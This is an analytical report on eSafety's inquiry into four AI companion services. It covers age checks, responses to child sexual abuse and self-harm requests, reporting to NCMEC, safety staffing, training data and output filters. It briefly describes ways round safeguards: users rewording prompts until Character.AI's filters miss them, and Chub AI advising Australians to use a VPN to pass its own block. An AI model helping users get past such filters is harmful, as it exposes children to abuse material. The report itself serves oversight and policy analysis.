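A sign-up form does not verify the date of birth a user types, so a child it rejects can try again with an earlier year. ParentsTogether Action researchers got their fictional 12-year-old onto Character.AI by registering her as 13. In an earlier transparency report, eSafety called it "flawed and inadequate" to rely solely on users to declare their age honestly.

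App store age ratings added little protection. A rating blocks a download only if the store also has information about the user. During the reporting period, Apple checked age only where parental controls were on, so a teenager whose parents had never set them up could download adult apps. Chub AI was rated 17+ on Apple's store, so a control set to that level would still have let 17-year-olds download it. Ratings also have no effect on people who open a service in a web browser, as users of Character.AI and Chub AI could. In February 2026, Apple announced stricter checks for adult apps in Australia, too late to affect the findings.

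In eSafety's 2026 survey, 2% of children aged 10 to 17 had at some point used a companion app meant for adults. That would be about 50,000 children, given eSafety's estimate of 2.5 million in the age group. The question covered any past use, so the figure does not show how many children used such apps during the three months of the inquiry.

### What happened to under-age users

Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi told eSafety that they permanently banned or suspended an account when they found that its user was below the minimum age. Chai said it took no action.

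Chai's answer is the worst of the four on this point. eSafety's summary does not show whether the company knew children were using an adult service and left them there, or had no means of finding them.

The other three companies' policy depended on their ability to discover a child's age, and eSafety did not publish the number of accounts they removed. There is some reason to doubt that they discovered many children, because in Andrew Clark's tests Nomi kept talking to a simulated teenager even after the teenager had given an age well under 18.

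Character.AI's minimum age was 13. A 15-year-old who had registered as an adult was old enough to use the service but was wrongly given the adult version. Banning users under 13 did not address this problem, which was probably more common than underage use because the service was so popular with teenagers.

### Character.AI's version for under-18s

Character.AI was the only one of the four with a separate version for children. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reported that the company introduced it in December 2024, after the first lawsuits, with a language model that the company said it had developed for teenagers within the previous month. The model was meant to avoid sensitive or suggestive replies. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* described the restrictions as a way to prevent romantic interactions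 in particular.

By the reporting period, the under-18 version had three layers of protection. The first was the model itself, which the company had trained more heavily to avoid harmful topics. The second was a set of classifiers that checked the conversation and blocked a larger share of it than they did for adults. A classifier typically scores how likely each message is to be, for example, sexual, and the company chooses the score at which to block it. Lowering that score catches more harmful messages but also blocks more innocent ones, such as a question about puberty. A company may accept these mistaken blocks for children but not for adults.

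The third layer limited which characters teenagers could use. ConductAtlas' *Under-18 Restricted AI Model* preserves the company's community guidelines as they stood in May 2026. According to these guidelines, users had created hundreds of millions of characters, and filters removed those connected with sensitive or mature topics from teenagers' selection. The company had ended open-ended chat for under-18s months before May 2026, but the guidelines match what it told eSafety about 2025.

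Character.AI also offered tools for parents and notified users under 18 when they had spent an hour on the service. The weekly email to parents showed how long a child had spent with each character but left out the conversations, so a parent could not learn from it that a character had been flirting with the child. THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reported that a teenager who had invited a parent could not stop the emails unless the parent confirmed the request. That was a sensible safeguard, but it helped only families who had set the feature up.

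The company told eSafety that it had worked on the under-18 version with ConnectSafely and the Digital Wellness Lab, two organisations that specialise in children's use of technology.

All of these protections depended on the age the user declared, a weakness that Common Sense Media had criticised in April 2025. A 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 got the adult model, the looser classifiers and the wider choice of characters, and did not get the one-hour notice for under-18s. A separate version for children can also give them a reason to lie about their age, because the more it restricts them, the more they gain by claiming to be adults.

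Children who gave their true age were not safe either. ParentsTogether Action recorded the 669 harmful replies on accounts registered as belonging to children. The replies came from popular characters that the narrower selection had evidently not excluded. Better age checks would have put more teenagers on the under-18 version, but would not have made that version safer.

By its own account, Character.AI filtered sexual material for adults too, so a child who lied about their age still had some protection there. The other three services generally could not offer as much.

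### Design choices on the other services

The switches for "not safe for work" material on Chai and Chub AI helped adults avoid sexual content but did not protect a curious 13-year-old, who could turn the material on as easily as anyone else.

Chub AI told eSafety that from July 2025 it had "completely blocked" adult-oriented and explicit companions for everyone in Australia. A block by country needs no age check, so it could have protected even children who lied about their age. But Australians who searched for some companions saw a message explaining that the law restricted some content in their country, followed by the advice "Please use a VPN". A VPN (virtual private network) can make a user in Australia appear to be in another country, so Chub AI was telling users how to get around its own block. The message would have reached children as well as adults.

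Chai used classifiers to flag characters that were inappropriate for children, then removed them from its public discovery feed and default search, which made users less likely to come across them by accident. Chai did not say that it deleted the characters, so users may still have been able to find them. Chai is an adults-only service, so it is odd that it sorted characters by their suitability for children but took no action against the children it found.

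Nomi placed more limits on what users could create. It blocked certain keywords and descriptions to stop users from creating characters that appeared to be minors, and it did not let them upload their own images for a companion to resemble. It also banned sharing companions, so a child could not meet a harmful character written by a stranger, as could happen on Character.AI. The limits on descriptions and images mainly protected children from being depicted in sexual material. They did much less to protect children using Nomi, who could still create an adult companion and have a sexual conversation with it.

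eSafety also asked whether the services reminded users that they were talking to an AI, told them how long they had been chatting, or encouraged them to seek help elsewhere. Chai, Chub AI and Nomi reported no robust measures of this kind. Nomi did put watermarks, which identify material as AI-generated, on content in its free version. A watermark on a picture may help someone who sees it later, but it does not interrupt a long conversation.

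THE Journal reported that Character.AI had notices reminding users that its characters were not real people. The notices' effect is uncertain, because Common Sense Media found that some characters claimed to be real despite them. They are a modest safeguard, since even a user who believes them may become attached to a character. But they are cheap to provide and need no information about the user's age, so their absence from the other three services is hard to excuse.

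### How age assurance works

The companies could have used stronger methods than self-declaration. A government-funded trial in Australia assessed more than 60 technologies from 48 suppliers, according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. The technologies fall into three groups.

Age verification relies on a known date of birth, for example from a passport or driver's licence. It can establish to the day when a user turns 18, if the document is genuine and belongs to that user. A child may borrow a parent's licence, so a careful service also compares the user's face with the photograph. The method excludes adults without suitable documents, and many people dislike giving such documents to a company that also holds their intimate conversations.

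Age estimation usually starts with a selfie. A model trained on faces of known age analyses features such as skin texture and bone structure, then estimates the person's age or gives an answer such as "over 18". The supplier can delete the picture afterwards, and some systems do all the processing on the user's phone. Other systems analyse a person's voice or hand movements.

Age inference estimates a user's age from information such as account history or patterns of behaviour. Companion services have an unusual amount of this information because users may talk about their teachers, homework or birthdays. But an adult may also talk about homework, and a child playing a character may claim to be 30. Inference also means analysing private conversations for a new purpose.

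### How accurate face estimation is

The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D*, published in August 2025, concluded that age estimation was practical and that services in Australia were already using it. The trial ran about 28,000 facial image tests, mostly on school students. The best systems' estimates were wrong by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average.

The errors that matter most for an age limit are those that place someone on the wrong side of it. That average doesn't show these errors, but the trial's results for a minimum age of 16 do.

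| True age | Share accepted as 16 or over |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% |
| 13 | 38% |
| 14 | 59% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 16 | 86% |
| 17 | 91% |
| 18 | 98% |

Almost three-quarters of the 15-year-olds passed. These figures combine six suppliers' systems and leave out two others that performed consistently badly, so the full results would have been worse. The accompanying text gives lower rates of wrongful rejection for 16- and 17-year-olds than the table does, but this discrepancy does not affect the figures for under-age users.

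Used this way, face estimation would be only a modest improvement on a form that accepts any date. The remedy is a buffer, which requires an estimated age well above the legal one. In an example from the trial, a service for adults accepts anyone whose estimated age is at least 21, refuses anyone who appears to be under 15 and asks everyone in between for a second check, such as a document. Both a 17-year-old who looks 19 and a 20-year-old who looks 20 would then have to prove their age, so the buffer keeps more children out but inconveniences some young adults.

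The Age Check Certification Scheme found that, for a minimum age of 18, wrongful acceptances fell towards zero once a service required an estimated age of 21 or 22. Tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) give reason for more caution. NIST continually evaluates age-estimation software on about 11 million official photographs, such as visa pictures and police mugshots. One of its measures, Challenge-25, counts how often the software judges a teenager aged 14 to 17 to be over 25. The measure copies the practice of shops that ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification.

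Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in NIST's results of 15 May 2026, even the best system on this measure would have let through 1.7% of teenagers at a threshold of 25, with a margin of about one percentage point either way. That threshold is several years above the level at which the Australian trial reported errors close to zero. The two evaluations used different photographs and software, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a service that set its threshold at 21 should still expect some children to get through.

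The accuracy of age-estimation software also depends on picture quality. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested the same software on different sets of photographs in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*. In results updated in August 2025, one of the most accurate programs was wrong by an average of 1.9 years on mugshots of people aged 18 to 24 and 3.0 years on visa photographs of the same age group. They also warn against judging age checks by average error, because it does not show how often the software greatly overestimates someone's age. Their evaluation did not cover disguises, cosmetics or other ways a determined teenager might well try to fool the software.

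The Guardian's analysis of the Australian trial's data found that the software was less accurate for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. The software was more likely to wrongly accept young people from these groups as old enough and to wrongly reject older people from them. The trial's final report had found no significant evidence of a systematic disparity across skin tones, but its volume on estimation reported a shortage of Indigenous faces in the training data and more wrongful acceptances among users with darker skin.

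None of this excuses the four companies' reliance on self-declaration. An adults-only service such as Chai or Nomi could have used face estimation with a generous buffer and checked documents in doubtful cases. This would have stopped most children who typed in a false date of birth. Character.AI had a harder task because it also had to separate 12-year-olds from 13-year-olds. In the Australian trial, the systems accepted 63% of 12-year-olds as 13 or over. Document checks are also a weaker fallback at that age, because 13-year-olds are too young for a driver's licence and may have no other photo identification to hand.

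## Responses to child sexual exploitation material and to self-harm

When a service detects a request for sexual material about a child, it can simply block the request, or it can also warn the user that the material is illegal, suspend or close the account, and report the user to the police or to NCMEC, which receives such reports in the United States. A user who writes about self-harm needs a quick referral to people who can help. eSafety asked the four companies what they did in both situations between July and September 2025.

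All four providers told eSafety that they considered child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) material and self-harm material unlawful or harmful. Their terms of service were less clear. Nomi's terms mentioned unlawful material but did not specifically prohibit using the service to generate CSEA material or instructions for self-harm. Chub AI's terms prohibited generating CSEA material but not encouraging suicide or self-harm.

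### Requests for sexual material about children

Australian rules already required much of the response. eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), in force since December 2024, covers AI services that can generate CSEA material. A company must remove any such material it becomes aware of, close the account of a user who repeatedly breaks its rules against the material, and stop that user from opening another. It must also prominently warn users in Australia who specifically seek images of child sexual abuse that doing so is risky and criminal.

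A service falls outside the rules for high-risk AI services if its controls leave no material risk that it will generate the worst content. Character.AI might have argued this, but the three services that permitted sexual content would have found that hard. The standard also applies only to users in Australia, whereas the companies generally described their worldwide practices.

On paper, Chub AI had the toughest response. When it detected a CSEA image in a user's prompt, it removed the image, told the user that the behaviour was criminal, deleted the account and reported the matter to an enforcement authority. But this answer covers only images, and Chub AI was built around written role-play. eSafety's summary mentions no similar penalty for users who typed a request for such material. This is consistent with the founder's earlier statement to Fortune that he moderated images and not the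 text of the role-play.

Character.AI treated known CSEA material differently from new material. Material is known if its hash is already in a database, while new material includes anything a user or a chatbot has just written. Character.AI told eSafety that it reported known material in prompts to NCMEC. When it detected new material in a prompt, it did not report it and did not suspend or ban the user. It did suspend or ban users whose prompts led a model to produce new CSEA material.

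As a result, users could lose their accounts if a request got through the filters and produced illegal material, but not if the filters caught it at once. Someone could therefore keep trying different wording to get past the filters without risking a ban for the failed attempts. Users of the under-18 version who tried to generate new CSEA material saw a pop-up admonishing them. Across the whole service, users saw a pop-up telling them to follow the company's rules whenever the service filtered an output.

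A reasonable argument against banning people for a single prompt is that a classifier may flag a survivor describing childhood abuse or a novelist writing about it, and that a clearly illegal output is firmer evidence. But this does not justify ignoring repeated attempts, which a moderator could review before deciding on a ban. Character.AI and Chai did ban accounts when other users reported CSEA images.

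When Chai's filters flagged a prompt, the model playing the character was replaced by one that Chai had trained to say the request was inappropriate. Chai said that in cases of CSEA material, this model refused to engage and condemned the content. eSafety found that Chai did not warn these users that what they were seeking was criminal, and it records no suspension or ban for the request itself. Chai's bans followed reports from other users, who could not see requests made in a private chat.

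Nomi did the least to stop people who persisted. It told users who asked for such images to stop, and saved their prompts for future red-teaming. A user who repeatedly tried to obtain CSEA material received a seven-day suspension, which eSafety said it did not consider "appropriate action regarding unlawful material". Saving the prompts was sensible, because real attempts can show testers what to look for. But letting these users return after a week is hard to reconcile with the standard's requirement to close the accounts of repeat offenders.

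The suspension looks even weaker next to Nomi's policy of permanently banning under-age users. An adult who repeatedly asked for sexual material about children lost access for a week, while a 17-year-old looking for a friend could lose their account permanently.

A warning about the law would have been the easiest improvement for both Chai and Nomi, because once a filter has detected a request, the service only has to display a fixed message. The message might stop someone who is curious or has persuaded themselves that a computer-generated picture is legal, and it can include the number of a service that helps people worried about their sexual thoughts. In eSafety's press release, the Commissioner called such warnings "proven deterrent measures", but neither the release nor the report cites a study of their effect.

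Other AI companies do use such warnings. The *2025 impact report* from Thorn, a US non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, describes 11 companies that had committed to its safety principles. The companies reported that they and their services had displayed millions of prevention and deterrence messages in response to prompts that broke the rules. This shows that the warnings are practical at scale, but not how many people they deterred. The Australian standard's specific duty to warn covers people seeking images, so it may not apply to a user who wants only a written role-play. eSafety's criticism of Chai and Nomi, however, concerned CSEA material in general.

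### Reports to NCMEC and the police

The standard also requires a company to notify an expert organisation, such as NCMEC, when it finds CSEA material on its service that it believes is not already known. Such material may be investigators' first sign that someone is abusing a child. Character.AI reported known material in prompts but not new material, which is the category this clause covers.

The company may have had a legal argument, because the clause concerns material "on the service" and a bare request for an illegal story may not itself be CSEA material. A prompt that describes a child in sexual detail would more clearly meet the Australian definition. eSafety's report says the standards require companies to report both known and new material, although the notification clause covers only material the company believes is not known. A separate clause requires companies to report material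 to the police, or as the law otherwise requires, when it is evidence of a serious and immediate threat to someone in Australia.

US law also requires US companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material, online enticement of children and child sex trafficking to NCMEC's CyberTipline, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), the duty begins when a company has "actual knowledge" of the facts. A company that does not look for abuse material is therefore less likely to have anything it must report.

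Chai and Nomi did not state that they reported CSEA material to any authority, although Chai had confirmed eight reports of such material during the three months and Nomi two. eSafety did not publish what those reports contained. If they concerned fictional text, the US duty to report may not have applied, but the Australian definition would still have covered sexual descriptions of a child.

NCMEC lists Character Technologies among 12 companies that each made at least 100 reports in 2025, with more than half of each company's reports lacking enough information to determine where the offence took place. US federal investigators can still see such a report, but NCMEC cannot refer it to the police force responsible for the area. Character.AI's answer that it reported known material is good evidence that it had a reporting procedure, but many of its reports may have been of little use to the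 police.

Forwarding every flagged prompt would not necessarily help. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, published in January 2026 on a Stanford University website, describes 380,000 reports that Amazon filed in six months after scanning its AI training data. All came from apparent matches with known abuse images, but many of the matches were false because Amazon had deliberately set its scanner to catch too much. The reports also contained too little detail for NCMEC to act on.

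Amazon had ticked a box marked "Generative AI" on NCMEC's form. Companies tick the same box for AI-generated pictures, uploads of known images and text prompts seeking abuse material, so newspapers and politicians mistook Amazon's reports for evidence of a large amount of AI-generated abuse material. Pfefferkorn's example shows why a person should check a flagged prompt and add details about the user before the company reports it. It does not justify reporting nothing, because NCMEC already handles reports of attempts. More than 182,000 of its reports in 2025 involved people possessing, generating or trying to generate AI-made abuse material.

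### Users who wrote about self-harm

Character.AI was the only one of the four services that eSafety found to be directing users to help. If a message contained a term on the company's list for suicide and self-harm, the service referred the user to support. Character.AI said it did the same for material about eating disorders. On the under-18 version, a classifier also checked the characters' replies, so a child could be referred to support without using a listed term.

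The extra check matters because a list of terms can miss euphemisms. The adult version used only the list, so children who had registered as adults did not get the extra check.

eSafety did not publish how often Character.AI made these referrals. California will soon collect such figures. State law requires companion chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service and to publish their procedure for doing so, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referral notices they issued. A count of zero on a large service would be a clear warning sign. A high count would be harder to interpret, because it could come from many users in distress or from an oversensitive filter.

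Chub AI did not check prompts for self-harm, so it offered no help to users who wrote about it. Nomi told users who asked for self-harm images to stop, as it did with CSEA images. That reply offers no help to someone who is thinking of hurting themselves, though it might suit someone looking for gore. In ordinary conversation, Nomi relied on the companion chatbot to detect that a user was upset and respond sympathetically.

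eSafety's finding about Chai is less certain, because its report contains two conflicting accounts. The key findings say that Chai did not direct users to support when it detected self-harm in their prompts, and the press release repeats this. But in the chapter on sentiment analysis, eSafety quotes Chai as saying that its substitute model provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". A reply that gives a distressed user the number of a crisis line would seem to be exactly the kind of referral that eSafety found missing.

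One possible explanation is that the substitute model was not fully in place by the end of September. Chai also told eSafety that it was "rolling out" a system to refuse and redirect messages about self-harm and CSEA material, and eSafety lists real-time redirection among the improvements that Chai made or planned after the notice. Another is that eSafety counted only a fixed notice from the service, while Chai counted advice that the model wrote in its own words. The two are not equivalent, because a model can leave out the number or get it wrong.

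The report does not resolve the conflict. On its help page, *Urgent Help and Support Services*, which was online by June 2026, Chai now promises both a safer reply and a separate notice referring the user to crisis services. The page does not establish what happened in 2025, so the finding that users received no referral is less certain for Chai than for Chub AI and Nomi.

Deciding when to refer a user is difficult. Several US states now require chatbot companies to detect suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods", but it is unclear when a user is expressing such thoughts, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*. On a role-play service, a despairing message may come from a despairing character. This is a good reason to be careful about ending conversations or alerting staff automatically, but a weak reason for not showing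 a phone number, because an unnecessary referral only briefly interrupts the user.

### Sentiment analysis and its alternatives

eSafety also asked about sentiment analysis, which none of the four companies used. With this method, a service could score each message as positive, negative or neutral and watch for a decline over the course of a conversation. If the user's mood seemed to be getting worse, the service could offer safer replies, suggest outside help, limit or stop the chat, or alert its safety staff.

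eSafety favours this approach because it could catch a conversation that is drifting towards harm before anyone uses a forbidden word. A user who writes on successive evenings that school is pointless, that nobody called and that sleep is the only good part of the day might never trigger a blocklist. eSafety acknowledges that some systems struggle with intent and coded language. It recommends suitably fine-tuned language models such as BERT, a model released by Google in 2018, which interprets each word in the context of the words around it.

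Chai said it deliberately avoided the method because it was "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling". A horror story is full of fear and misery even when its author is enjoying writing it. Chai said it instead used intent classification, which is meant to identify what the user wants from the conversation.

Chai's objection is sound but limited. Even outside fiction, a user's mood is a poor guide to danger. A system that looked only for negative feelings could miss a user who has decided to die but sounds calm, or a character that is affectionate throughout while grooming a child.

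The disagreement is partly about terminology. eSafety defines sentiment analysis as sorting text by mood, then recommends models that can interpret intent and detect a shift towards self-harm, which is close to what Chai says it already used. eSafety's report contains no figures on how often Chai's method recognised a user in danger, which would be more useful to know. Intent classification also has difficulty with fiction, because the system has to determine whether the wish to die belongs to the user or the character.

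Nomi gave a different reason. It told eSafety that a language model learns to detect users' feelings during training, and that a well-trained one responds to distress more intuitively and empathetically than a separate tool would. Language models can recognise distress in ordinary writing, but if Nomi's model misunderstands a message, its reply will be wrong and no other system will send the user to a crisis line or alert staff. Nomi had already missed a euphemism for suicide in Clark's tests.

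Character.AI said it was working on a sentiment analysis system that could detect negative emotions and intervene in a crisis. Such a system would have to rely on what users wrote. In eSafety's 2026 survey, 47% of children who had used an AI companion or assistant said that one had made them feel something negative. Of those children, 45% had at least sometimes told the chatbot how they felt, and many of the others probably gave little sign of it.

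### Confirmed reports of harmful material

eSafety also asked how many reports from users and others the companies had received worldwide during the three months and confirmed as breaches of their terms of service.

| Service | CSEA material | Pornography | Self-harm material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 1,527 | 3,164 | 642 |
| Chub AI | 47 | Not mentioned in its terms | Not mentioned in its terms |
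| Chai | 8 | 504 | 28 |
| Nomi | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The table does not show that Character.AI was by far the most dangerous of the four or that Nomi was the safest. Character.AI had many more users, which accounts for some of the difference but probably not most of it. About five times as many Australian children had used Character.AI as Chai, yet Character.AI confirmed about 190 times as many reports of CSEA material. This comparison is rough because the survey covered only Australian children, while the reports came from users of all ages around the world.

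A report enters the table only if someone sees the material, objects to it and tells the company, and the company agrees that it broke the rules. Strict rules therefore produce more confirmed reports. Character.AI prohibited pornography and confirmed 3,164 reports of it, while Chub AI's terms did not mention pornography, so it could not have counted as a breach there.

A service's design also affects how many reports it receives. On Character.AI, a stranger can come across an offensive character and report it, but a Nomi companion belongs to one person, who is unlikely to complain after asking it for illegal material. A child who enjoys a companion's attention may not complain either, and may not recognise a sexual approach as something to report. Nomi's two confirmed reports of CSEA material are therefore weak evidence of how much its users generated.

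Chub AI said that all 47 of its reports concerned drawings and came from "trusted flaggers", people or organisations recognised as experts in finding illegal content. Apparently, none of the confirmed reports of CSEA material came from ordinary users. Experts looking at pictures on a website would not have seen what people wrote in private conversations.

Even Character.AI's figures probably capture only a small part of the problem. ParentsTogether Action's researchers recorded 296 replies involving grooming or sexual exploitation in about 50 hours of conversation. The service's users worldwide produced only about five times as many confirmed reports of CSEA material in three months. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the researchers were looking for harmful replies and used their own definition. But the gap is large enough to suggest that most harmful conversations never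 led to a report.

### Safety staff

Services need staff to review user reports. On 30 September 2025, Character.AI had 37 people working on trust and safety (preventing and responding to harm on a service). Sixteen were moderators, five were engineers who spent at least half their time on safety, and 16 had other safety roles. Chai reported the equivalent of 6.5 people, a mixture of moderators and engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on this work. Chub AI and Nomi had no dedicated trust and safety staff, although Nomi said its seven employees spent some of their time on safety.

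eSafety considered the numbers at both Character.AI and Chai limited. Character.AI's confirmed reports in the three categories came to about 58 a day, which 16 moderators could probably manage. But they also had to read the reports that turned out to be unfounded, and the service's users had created far more characters than a team of that size could review. The company had to rely on automated tools for most of its moderation.

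A service that relies on such tools still needs people to check whether the filters are working, hear appeals from users banned by mistake, and decide whether a flagged prompt is a crime, a story or a plea for help. Nomi's enforcement may have been weak partly because nobody had time to make those decisions. Its seven-day suspension required no judgement about a particular user, but a permanent ban or a useful report to NCMEC would have required someone to look at the case.

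The Australian standard requires a company to "have, or have access to" enough qualified people to comply with its rules at all times, but sets no minimum number of staff. A small company can therefore use outside help. Eleven of Character.AI's 16 moderators were contractors, and Nomi could also have hired a few contractors.

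## AI models, training data and filters

The four companies had so few safety staff that they had to rely on software to catch most harmful material. eSafety asked which AI models they ran and where they checked for new CSEA material, self-harm material and pornography. Character.AI reported checks at almost every stage, Chai had a few gaps, and Chub AI and Nomi had large gaps.

### Why one service runs several models

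A companion that chats, sends selfies and speaks aloud needs a language model to write its replies, an image generator to make the pictures and a speech model to turn text into sound. Other models do background work, such as scoring replies for quality or safety. A company may also use different language models for different users or situations. Character.AI had a separate one for under-18s, and Chai switched to another when its filters flagged a message.

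eSafety asked about the models in regular use on 30 September 2025 and distinguished four main types:

- A proprietary model is one that a company develops for its own exclusive use.
- A commercial baseline model is one that another company has released, in its original form.
- A commercial fine-tuned model is one that another company trained further before releasing it.
- A community fine-tuned model is one that members of a sharing platform, such as Hugging Face, have adapted and published for others to use.

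A company has the most control over its own proprietary model because it can choose the training data. If it uses someone else's model, it may not know what data the model was trained on. It can still train that model further and filter its inputs and outputs, so eSafety holds companies responsible for filtering no matter who made the model.

Chub AI used only community fine-tuned models and had further trained 56% of them itself. Nomi relied mostly on commercial baseline models (67%), with 17% proprietary and 17% community fine-tuned. At Character.AI, 52% of the models were commercial fine-tuned, 33% proprietary and 15% community fine-tuned. Chai had the largest proprietary share, at 44%, with 33% commercial fine-tuned and 22% commercial baseline.

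Character.AI originally built its own models from scratch. In August 2024 it announced that it would make more use of other companies' models, in a statement quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2024). Futurism's *Billion Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI* reports that the chief executive, Karandeep Anand, later told Wired that the company had moved away from building its own models and relied more than ever on openly available ones such as DeepSeek and Meta's Llama. The answers to eSafety are consistent with this, since two-thirds of the company's models came from elsewhere.

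A "proprietary" model may still depend heavily on other companies. Nomi told eSafety that it did no initial training on its proprietary model, so someone else must have trained the model Nomi started from. Chai left the hosting and safety mechanisms of one proprietary model to an outside partner.

Fine-tuning a model to stay in character or to write with fewer restrictions can also weaken the safeguards that its original maker built in, as Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025) warn in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*. Companion services want models that do both, so they cannot assume that a model is as safe after fine-tuning as it was before.

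### How many models the percentages represent

The percentages eSafety published give some idea of how many models each company ran. For Nomi, the smallest total that produces 17%, 67% and 17% is six, because one model is 16.7% of six and four are 66.7%. The other percentages for Nomi's models, such as 33%, 50% and 83%, also correspond to whole numbers out of six.

The same calculation gives at least nine models for Chai, because 44%, 22% and 33% match four, two and three out of nine. Chub AI's 56% matches five out of nine. Character.AI's percentages require at least 27 models, although one of its training-data percentages would then be one percentage point too high.

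These totals are an inference, and multiples of them also fit. Nomi, for example, could have had 12 or 18 models. eSafety refers to Nomi's "main proprietary model", which could mean that Nomi had more than one proprietary model, in which case the total would be at least 12.

If Nomi had six models, "33% of models" means two, and adding a filter to one more would have raised the figure to 50%. Small differences between the companies' percentages therefore mean little. In several places Chub AI reported no checks at all, which means the same however many models it had.

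### Training data

A model that learns from sexual material about children can reproduce it. According to *eSafety Commissioner issues notices to 4 AI companies*, a briefing by the law firm MinterEllison, the reasonable steps a company can take under the Expectations include keeping unlawful and harmful material out of training data as far as is reasonably practicable. eSafety points out that even without sexual material about children in its training data, a model trained on innocent pictures of children and on adult pornography may still be able to generate CSEA material by combining what it learned from each.

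Only Chai and Character.AI described checks on initial training data, the large collection of material from which a model first learns. Chai said it used classifiers and language analysis tools to look for CSEA material, self-harm material and pornography in the data for 75% of its proprietary models. eSafety considered the other 25% out of scope because they did not generate text, images or video.

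Character.AI reported similar checks for 79% of its proprietary models. For another 11%, it relied on datasets that other companies had "already reviewed and processed" to remove harmful material. This is a weaker assurance, because eSafety's summary does not identify those companies or describe how thorough their reviews were. The remaining models were out of scope.

None of the four companies used hash matching to look for known abuse images in the training data of proprietary models. Chai and Nomi said they did not train models on images, which is a reasonable explanation for a model that only writes text. But Nomi's companions also sent pictures. The image generators behind them must have been trained on images, which Nomi's answer does not cover.

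That gap affects all four services, because eSafety's figures for initial training data covered only proprietary models. Chai's checks covered about a third of all its models, and Character.AI's about a quarter. Chub AI had no proprietary models, and Nomi had not done the initial training of its proprietary models, so the report contains no evidence of checks on the initial training data of any model at either service.

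### Fine-tuning on users' conversations

Chai, Character.AI and Nomi told eSafety that they fine-tuned models on users' past conversations, both individually and collectively. One person's history can help a companion suit that person, while training on everyone's conversations changes how the model responds to all users.

Collective training can spread harmful behaviour. If many adults rate a character's jealous or sexual replies highly, or talk to it for longer, training on those signals makes similar replies more likely for everyone, including children who never asked for them. Chai and Nomi also had no robust way to keep children out, so children's conversations could have ended up in the training data.

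All three companies reported some protection against this. Character.AI said it checked the fine-tuning data for all its models for CSEA material, self-harm material and pornography. Chai said it removed harmful content before training and used a "Family Friendly Score" to penalise toxic replies.

Nomi used a classifier to detect CSEA and self-harm material during reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rate or compare a model's replies, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Nomi did not mention checking for pornography at this stage, which is unsurprising because the service allowed adults to have sexual conversations. But a child who got past the sign-up form would have talked to the same models.

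Chub AI did not train its models on users' conversations. It fine-tuned 56% of them on other material, and said it had added nothing to that material since 2023. It checked the material for new CSEA content for only 11% of models, and never checked it for self-harm or pornography. eSafety's wording suggests that the 11% is a share of the fine-tuned models. But if Chub AI had nine models, the smallest total that fits the 56% figure, the 11% makes more sense as one of all nine. Chub AI would then have checked the data for one of the five models it fine-tuned.

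Old, fixed training data cannot include new harmful conversations. But it is also easier to check, because the company has to check it only once. Two years was long enough for the company to do this for every model.

### Filters on prompts and outputs

Filters are the last chance to stop harmful material before a user sees it. The table shows eSafety's figures for the share of each company's models that had checks for new CSEA material, self-harm material and pornography.

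| Service and material | Prompts checked | Prompts not checked | Outputs checked | Outputs not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI: all three | 100% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| Chai: all three | 33% | 22% | 22% | 11% |
| Chub AI: new CSEA material | 56% | 44% | 0% | 89% |
| Chub AI: self-harm, pornography | 0% | 100% | 0% | 89% |
| Nomi: new CSEA material | 67% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| Nomi: self-harm | 50% | 50% | 17% or 83% | 83% or 17% |
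| Nomi: pornography | 50% | 50% | 33% or 67% | 67% or 33% |

Where two figures do not add up to 100%, eSafety considered the remaining models out of scope, for example because they only turned text into speech. Chai's prompt figures also leave out the 11% of its models that it did not host itself.

Character.AI's filters had the most complete coverage. It checked prompts with classifiers in its under-18 version and with both classifiers and blocklists on its other models. It also used classifiers on the outputs of every relevant model.

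Chai had no prompt checks on 22% of its models, but this may be less serious than it looks because those were probably speech models, which read out text that another model had already written. Speech models were included in the figures for prompt checks but not in those for output checks, and eSafety's key findings criticise Chai's text, image and video models only for missing output checks.

Only a third of Chai's models were in scope, so the 11% without output checks made up a third of those in scope. This gap came from the model hosted by the outside partner, which checked prompts but not outputs. Chai said the prompt checks led to harmful outputs "being blocked at the infrastructure level", but prompt checks don't stop a model from giving a harmful reply to an innocent prompt.

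For the models it hosted itself, Chai used a reward model, which scores replies by how desirable they are. A company can use the scores to train a chatbot or to choose between possible replies. Either use makes harmful replies less likely but may not block every one. eSafety counted the reward model as an output check without explaining how Chai used it.

Chub AI's only filter for new CSEA material in prompts was a blocklist, which is easy to evade. It did not filter outputs and instead chose models it believed were less likely to generate adult content. The choice of model can make a large difference, but Chub AI did not check any outputs, so it could not tell whether the models it chose generated less of this content.

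eSafety's account of Nomi contradicts itself. According to the text, Nomi had no output checks for self-harm material on 17% of its models, but the description of the accompanying figure puts this at 83%. For pornography, the text has 33% without checks and the figure 67%. In both cases, one version seems to have swapped the models that had checks with those that did not.

The figure is somewhat more plausible than the text. It shows Nomi checking outputs for CSEA material on half its models and for the other two kinds on fewer, the same order of priority as in its prompt checks. If the text were right, Nomi would have checked outputs for self-harm on 83% of its models but for CSEA material on only 50%, which is possible but would be odd. In both versions, half of Nomi's models had no output check for CSEA material.

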